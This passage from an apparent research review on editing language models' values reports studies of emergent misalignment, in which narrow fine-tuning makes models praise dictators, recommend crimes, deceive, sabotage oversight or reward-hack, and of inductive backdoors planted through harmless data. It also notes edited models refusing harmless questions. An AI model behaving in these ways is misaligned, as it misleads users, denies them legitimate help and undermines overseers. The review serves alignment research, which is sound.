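|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.2 | 55.3 | 52.2 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.7 | 74.8 | 60.6 | 93.6 |

On Mistral, the weight edit alone added 12 points and the instruction alone added 26. Using both worked much better than using either one, so the edit clearly contributed, but the combined results also depend on the instruction.

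It is also unclear what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues found that some edited models refused harmless questions, including one about which city hosts the International Criminal Court. They call this overfitting, and also noticed a tendency to repeat sentences. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) reports similar problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model rejected reasonable requests after editing with DINM, and produced strings of meaningless characters or repeated sentences after fine-tuning or editing with WISE. The usual evaluation still counted such outputs as safe.

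Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, call this pseudo-detoxification. In their example, an edited model answers a harmful request by repeating the word "car". They tested DINM and a form of fine-tuning on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights, including Qwen3-8B, and added a detector for extreme repetition. With one common setting, DINM almost eliminated unsafe responses to 50 test requests but also produced severe repetition. Stronger edits generally made the output safer and more repetitive.

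The safety gains also shrank when Dong and colleagues edited against several unsafe behaviours at once. They translated 100 test cases from English into eight other languages and found that the edits worked within a language or across languages only for some combinations of model and method. Refusals taught by editing sometimes failed to transfer between languages, much as edited facts do.

Wang and colleagues had hoped that DINM would remove the source of toxic output, whereas ordinary safety training only bypasses it. Their evidence is a 2.72% drop in the toxicity of the edited part of Mistral, as measured with a probe. They call the proposed mechanism hypothetical, and such a small change can hardly explain a near doubling in safe responses.

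### Stereotypes

Social bias needs another kind of test, because no single answer expresses a stereotype. In *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ mainly in how stereotyped they are. They kept only the pairs in which the unedited model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, then edited the model to make the less stereotyped sentence more probable.

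Single ROME edits to Llama-2-7B succeeded for 95.8% of the sentence pairs. In 94.6% of cases, the less stereotyped sentence also became more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotyped one. But when Yan and colleagues paraphrased the less stereotyped sentence too, the success rate fell to 4.95%. None of the seven methods scored above 6.3% on this third test, and an in-context method that scored 100% on the first two tests scored zero.

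The last test is very strict. With three paraphrases of each sentence, success requires

P(uᵢ) > P(sⱼ) for every i and j

where uᵢ is a paraphrase of the less stereotyped sentence and sⱼ a paraphrase of the stereotyped one. The least probable of the first group has to beat the most probable of the second. A sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, so a long or awkward paraphrase could fail for reasons unrelated to bias. The low score shows that the edits mainly raised the probability of one exact sentence, but it probably exaggerates how little they affected the stereotype.

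Yan and colleagues also tested whether edits about one kind of bias affected others, using race, gender, religion and profession. The unedited model preferred the more stereotyped sentence in every pair. After a sequence of ROME edits about race, it preferred the less stereotyped sentence in 46% of the pairs about race, 34% of those about gender, 25% about religion and 34% about profession. The researchers conclude that edits can generalize to other kinds of bias.

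Damage to the model could produce the same figures. If the edits had made its preferences random, it would have chosen the less stereotyped sentence in half the pairs. Other results suggest such damage. After sequential ROME edits, accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. The bias score on a separate test fell from 66.9 to 47.5. A score of 50 means no overall preference for stereotypes, but a model that can't distinguish the sentences would also score about 50. Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes preserved reasoning almost completely, but it lowered the bias score by only about two points.

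### Personality

A personality trait is usually understood as a tendency that appears across many situations, but the first benchmark for editing personality confines each trait to one topic. In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) edited a model's opinion of a topic, such as the band Coldplay, to sound neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. A neurotic reply might describe feeling overwhelmed by the band's popularity. The model's opinions on other topics were supposed to stay the same, so the benchmark counted any spread of the trait as damage.

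To test generalization, the researchers had the edited model write new opinions and used a classifier to judge whether they showed the intended trait. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, MEND produced the trait in only 29.8% of opinions, even after the researchers discarded incoherent ones. Guessing among the three possible traits would give about 33%. A prompt describing the trait reached 68.5%, and a prompt with examples reached 72.0%. MEND changed opinions on other topics much less than these prompts did, but this is little evidence that its edits were precise, since it did not produce the trait on the intended topic more often than guessing would.

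As with factual edits, the ranking of methods depended on the metric. SERAC scored highest when Mao and colleagues compared the probabilities of prewritten opinions, but it could not generate fluent opinions. They did not test ROME. On the largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion weights, they tested only the two kinds of prompt, which produced the intended trait in 60.5% and 71.5% of opinions.

*Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a harder test in which the prompt explicitly asks for one personality and the edit is meant to produce another. The success of each editing method it compares varied widely across six such conversions between neuroticism, agreeableness and extraversion. Some traits therefore seem easier to override than others, so an average over several traits can hide failed edits.

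## Are values enough like facts for the same failures to be expected?

Researchers trying to edit a model's values have changed different things, such as the word that completes a moral sentence, the choice between two answers, or an opinion about a band. All of these can be called values because the word can mean what a model says it values, its verdicts on particular cases, its tendency to act in a certain way, or a goal that guides its planning. An edit could change any one of these four without changing the others. The table shows what each would mean for honesty.

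| Target | Example | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated value | The model says that it cares about honesty | Ask what it values |
| Verdict | The model judges a seller's lie to be wrong | Describe cases and ask for a judgement |
| Tendency to act | The model does not mislead customers when it works for a shop | Give it work in which misleading someone would help |
| Goal | The model rejects plans that depend on deceiving someone | Change the circumstances and see whether its new plans still avoid deception |

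Most moral edits have tried to change a model's verdicts. In BehaviorBench, Huang and colleagues also edited actions, but the models mostly described what they would do rather than doing it. Results for one target can be a poor guide to results for another. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test for malicious or unethical answers, yet it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

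### An edit against deceiving users

Suppose a shop wants its AI assistant to refuse to deceive users. A developer could write this as a triple, with "deceiving a user" as the subject and "refuses" as the object, and edit the model until it completes the corresponding sentence correctly. That would establish only a stated value, but the shop wants much more to follow from it.

The edit should carry over to reworded cases, such as "giving a buyer the wrong impression", and to tasks in which nobody mentions deception. If the manager asks for a banner that reads "Only two left!" and the warehouse holds 500, the assistant should decline. To do so, it has to compare the banner with the stock list and realize that customers will believe the banner.

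In other cases, the refusal conflicts with another aim. For example, the manager may have told the assistant to increase sales, and the refusal should outweigh that instruction. An instruction to keep wholesale prices confidential is different, because the assistant can decline to discuss them without saying anything false.

The assistant should still make legitimate exceptions, such as helping a user write a detective story with a lying narrator, playing a bluffing game, or playing a dishonest salesman so the user can practise haggling. These cases are equivalent to a specificity test for a factual edit, but context matters more here. "This is my final offer" may be a lie in a real sale and harmless in haggling practice. ROME averages its key vector over random openings so that the edit works regardless of the preceding text, but here the preceding text determines whether the edit should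 apply.

Like the edit about Rome, the new sentence leaves some consequences open, such as whether the assistant may omit a product's minor flaw or how frank it should be about a customer's handmade gift. A new sibling for Prince changes a fairly short list of facts, but new requests will keep giving the assistant new ways to deceive.

### Why the factual failures might carry over

The editing formulas are the same whether or not the content is factual. A ROME edit also shifts the output for other keys that overlap with the edited one, whether its target vector leads to "Paris" or to "refuses". The shift depends on how the model represents the phrases, which may not match their moral relevance. The keys for "deceiving an opponent" and "deceiving a user" are probably close, although bluffing in a game is one of the exceptions. The key for "Only two left!" is probably far from both.

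A value also has no single subject token. When Ripa and Davies used ROME to edit moral verdicts, the edits usually failed on reworded actions, apparently for this reason. The banner task is harder still because it contains no description of the action. The model might recognize the deception partway through its computation, as GPT-J identified Spain in the question about Picasso's country, but by then the computation could already have passed the edited layer. Nobody seems to have traced this for deception. If the explanation is right, an edited assistant should do better when it first writes that the banner would deceive customers, because its own text would then contain the edited phrase or something close to it.

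The argument that edit data do not determine a unique model applies here too. Many models would complete the edited sentence with "refuses", and some would still write the banner. A developer can at least list the main consequences of a factual edit and train on them, but any list of situations in which someone might be misled would be incomplete.

### Emergent misalignment

The main reason to expect different failures is that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere. In 2025, in work later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this appeared in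 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the model seemed to have learned something from the intention behind the code.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. The model became broadly misaligned whichever field the incorrect answers came from, but not when it was trained on correct answers. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

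Reinforcement learning also caused broad misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the researchers rewarded it for inaccurate answers. The reward was only a number and contained no example of bad character. The researchers suggest that a misaligned disposition is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

To look for this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal vectors into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component has its own direction d. The researchers took the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad data. They then steered the model with each one, which means replacing the vector h at every token of one middle layer with

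h′ = h + s·d

where s sets the strength. A positive s makes the component stronger, and a negative s suppresses it. Ten components had the largest effects on misalignment. The most powerful responded to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

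Wang and colleagues think a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. Those characters also have other habits, so the model's behaviour changes on other subjects.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a 2026 experiment that bears directly on the shop's assistant. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. It also made the model less honest in general, lowering its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the MASK score to between 75% and 79%, well above where it started, but 21% to 24% of answers to questions outside MASK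 were still misaligned. Honesty therefore seems to be related to the wider disposition but distinct from it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which other components could cause.

If an edit against deception strengthened such a shared direction, the assistant might well refuse to write the banner, even though no one had trained it on banners. It might also refuse to write the lying narrator. That failure would be spillover, whereas factual edits usually fail by not reaching the consequences of the edited fact. Models that refused harmless questions after a single safety edit with DINM may be an example.

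### When facts change a character

Training on facts can have the same effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. On questions unrelated to birds, it then answered as if it were in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical details that match Adolf Hitler, each harmless and none enough to identify him. The model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes the risk that an attacker could cause such effects by carefully selecting harmless data.

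*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes the nineteenth-century persona among its target behaviours and checks for it with 81 questions. Some ask for the year directly, and others ask where a seriously ill person should go or how to tell that a storm is coming. Few tests of factual editing check for anything similar. A single edit to a musician's birthplace gives little evidence of character, but a thousand edits that all reflect one period or point of view might suggest a persona, and the usual specificity questions would not detect it.

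### How far the effect holds up

Later work found that personas play a similar role in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. The training strengthened components related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and the personas people use to get around safety training, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

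Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference between the internal vectors reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The main directions of this difference overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, with a score of 0.513 where chance would give 0.0008. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model produced a rate of up to 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method could not separate that behaviour from the misalignment.

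Nadaf did not reproduce the original contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code framed as educational. After training on the insecure version, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. The first step of training pushed slightly harder toward misalignment with the insecure version, but this difference did not show in the answers. The experiment used one fairly small model, so it doesn't overturn the finding for GPT-4o, but it makes the role of intention less certain.

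The spread is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that some questions produced far more misalignment than others, and that the model's internal vectors for a question before training partly predicted how it would answer afterwards. The effect can also be shallow, as Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it left the model more likely to write insecure code.

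The most systematic measurements come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice, or to be sycophantic, on one subject, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

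Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For a given pair of subjects, all five models fell roughly on the same line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth very well for sycophancy but less reliably for unsafe advice.

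The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers. For unsafe medical advice that spread to home repairs, β was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe answers to 97.7% of medical questions would give them to about 60% of repair questions with the steeper slope and about 40% with the shallower one. Layer depth made no clear difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often on new subjects as on the training subject. Dispositions evidently differ in how far they spread, and a tendency to deceive could resemble either unsafe medical advice or sycophancy.

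Context also affects how far a trained behavior spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models trained to behave in a certain way only under a particular persona, such as a competitor. Before this training, the researchers made the model respond under that persona much as it does by default. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, then spread much further. The gap measuring how much reward hacking was confined to the training persona fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

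### What fine-tuning can say about weight edits

These experiments used fine-tuning or steering, usually with thousands of examples, so they show more about how models organize dispositions than about what a rank-one edit would do. Sutradhar and Roger mention both narrow fine-tuning and targeted edits as ways to shift behaviour far beyond what was trained, but they may do so for different reasons.

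Turner and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Wang and colleagues, produced emergent misalignment with adapters as small as a rank-one change to a single weight matrix, which has the same mathematical form as a ROME edit. The size of the change therefore does not seem to be the obstacle. The difference lies in which inputs the change responds to, as the two-coordinate example from the ROME method can illustrate.

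In that example, the edited key (1, 1) had to return (2, 1), and ordinary text used the first coordinate more heavily. Adding a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) would also produce the required output. Like ROME's and AlphaEdit's changes, this one has rank one, but it affects everything that uses the first coordinate. It moves the output for (1, 0) by 1, whereas ROME moves it by 0.2 and AlphaEdit doesn't change it.

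Fine-tuning on thousands of varied examples favours a change like the last one, because the update is driven by whatever those examples have in common. ROME and AlphaEdit are designed to avoid heavily used directions to protect other knowledge. If a disposition depends on such directions, these methods should tend to miss it. A ROME edit against deception would then probably fail as factual edits do, while fine-tuning on many refusals would be more likely to generalise too broadly. This is an inference from the formulas, and directly comparing ROME and fine-tuning on the same disposition would be a better test.

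Editing weights may also fail to remove a disposition. Nadaf tried three weight edits on already misaligned models, and the disposition survived all of them. After the most precise edit, misalignment returned at the same dose of the persona signal as without the edit, and about 97% of that signal had re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. This resembles the recovery of old facts from models edited with ROME, though the methods were different.

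### Overwriting a goal

The most ambitious proposal is to change the model's goal itself. Erasing facts can remove some of the means of pursuing a harmful goal but leave the goal unchanged. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* (2023) imagines a chatbot that must not help users find poisonous mushrooms. Its developers erase every fact about which mushrooms are poisonous and where they grow. If the chatbot still aimed to harm people, it could tell them that foraging is safe and that the warnings are a conspiracy, or learn the missing facts from a document in the conversation.

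John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed to "just retarget the search". The proposal assumes that an advanced AI will develop an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. It also assumes that the AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever target it is given. With good enough tools for reading the model's internals, researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search.

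In symbols, such a system chooses the plan

a∗ = argmax over a of U(M(a))

where M predicts the outcome of plan a and U scores that outcome. Retargeting replaces U and keeps M. If the shop's assistant worked in this way and the new U gave a low score to any outcome in which a customer believed something false, it would reject the banner, and every other trick that it could foresee, without a separate edit for each. The planner would work out the ripple effects. The developer would still have to define U so that it allowed detective stories.

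Wentworth acknowledges that choosing the target remains hard, and that a superintelligent system aimed at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous. Retargeting is attractive because it would remove a different problem, the risk that training gives a system a goal its developers did not intend.

Critics doubted that AI systems would have such a search process. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that search is inefficient compared with specialized shortcuts. A model might compare many plans, but the outcome would depend mostly on which plans it generated. Retargeting the search would not change those plans, so an assistant that could generate only sales tricks would still have no honest plan to choose.

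Shah also pointed out that a search process relies on shortcuts suited to its goal, so changing the goal would mean changing the shortcuts too. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. People can also take on almost any task someone gives them, which suggests they have a search process of this kind. Shah accepted that a system could work as Wentworth described but still expected most to be more specialized.

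Another commenter made a similar objection using Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging whether a move will help it win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would be useless, and finding new ones would probably take a separate round of learning.

The disagreement continues. Reasoning models now compare options in writing before they answer, so they clearly do some kind of search, but much of it happens in text rather than in a component that someone could rewire. Wentworth still held to the plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), which treats a better theory of abstraction as the main thing missing. A commenter there objected to the other assumption, arguing that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how the human mind is built, so an AI might have no natural equivalent for a developer to point to.

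*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) reports a small, direct test of the idea on an agent with about 5 million weights, trained to survive, fight and gather resources in a simple game. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its internal vectors, but no better than from the contents of the game screen alone. Steering with the probes' directions did not give the agent new goals. Changing the weights worked better. The researcher fine-tuned copies of the agent for single tasks, such as hunting cows, and moved a small part of the changed weights into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough to make the original do as well as the fine-tuned copy.

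The transplanted weights seemed to strengthen task-specific reflexes without any long-term planning. Each task had its own set of weights, and the agent had no shared place to insert a new goal. The study suggests that this may matter less for agents built on language models, whose training text covers almost anything a developer might want them to pursue.
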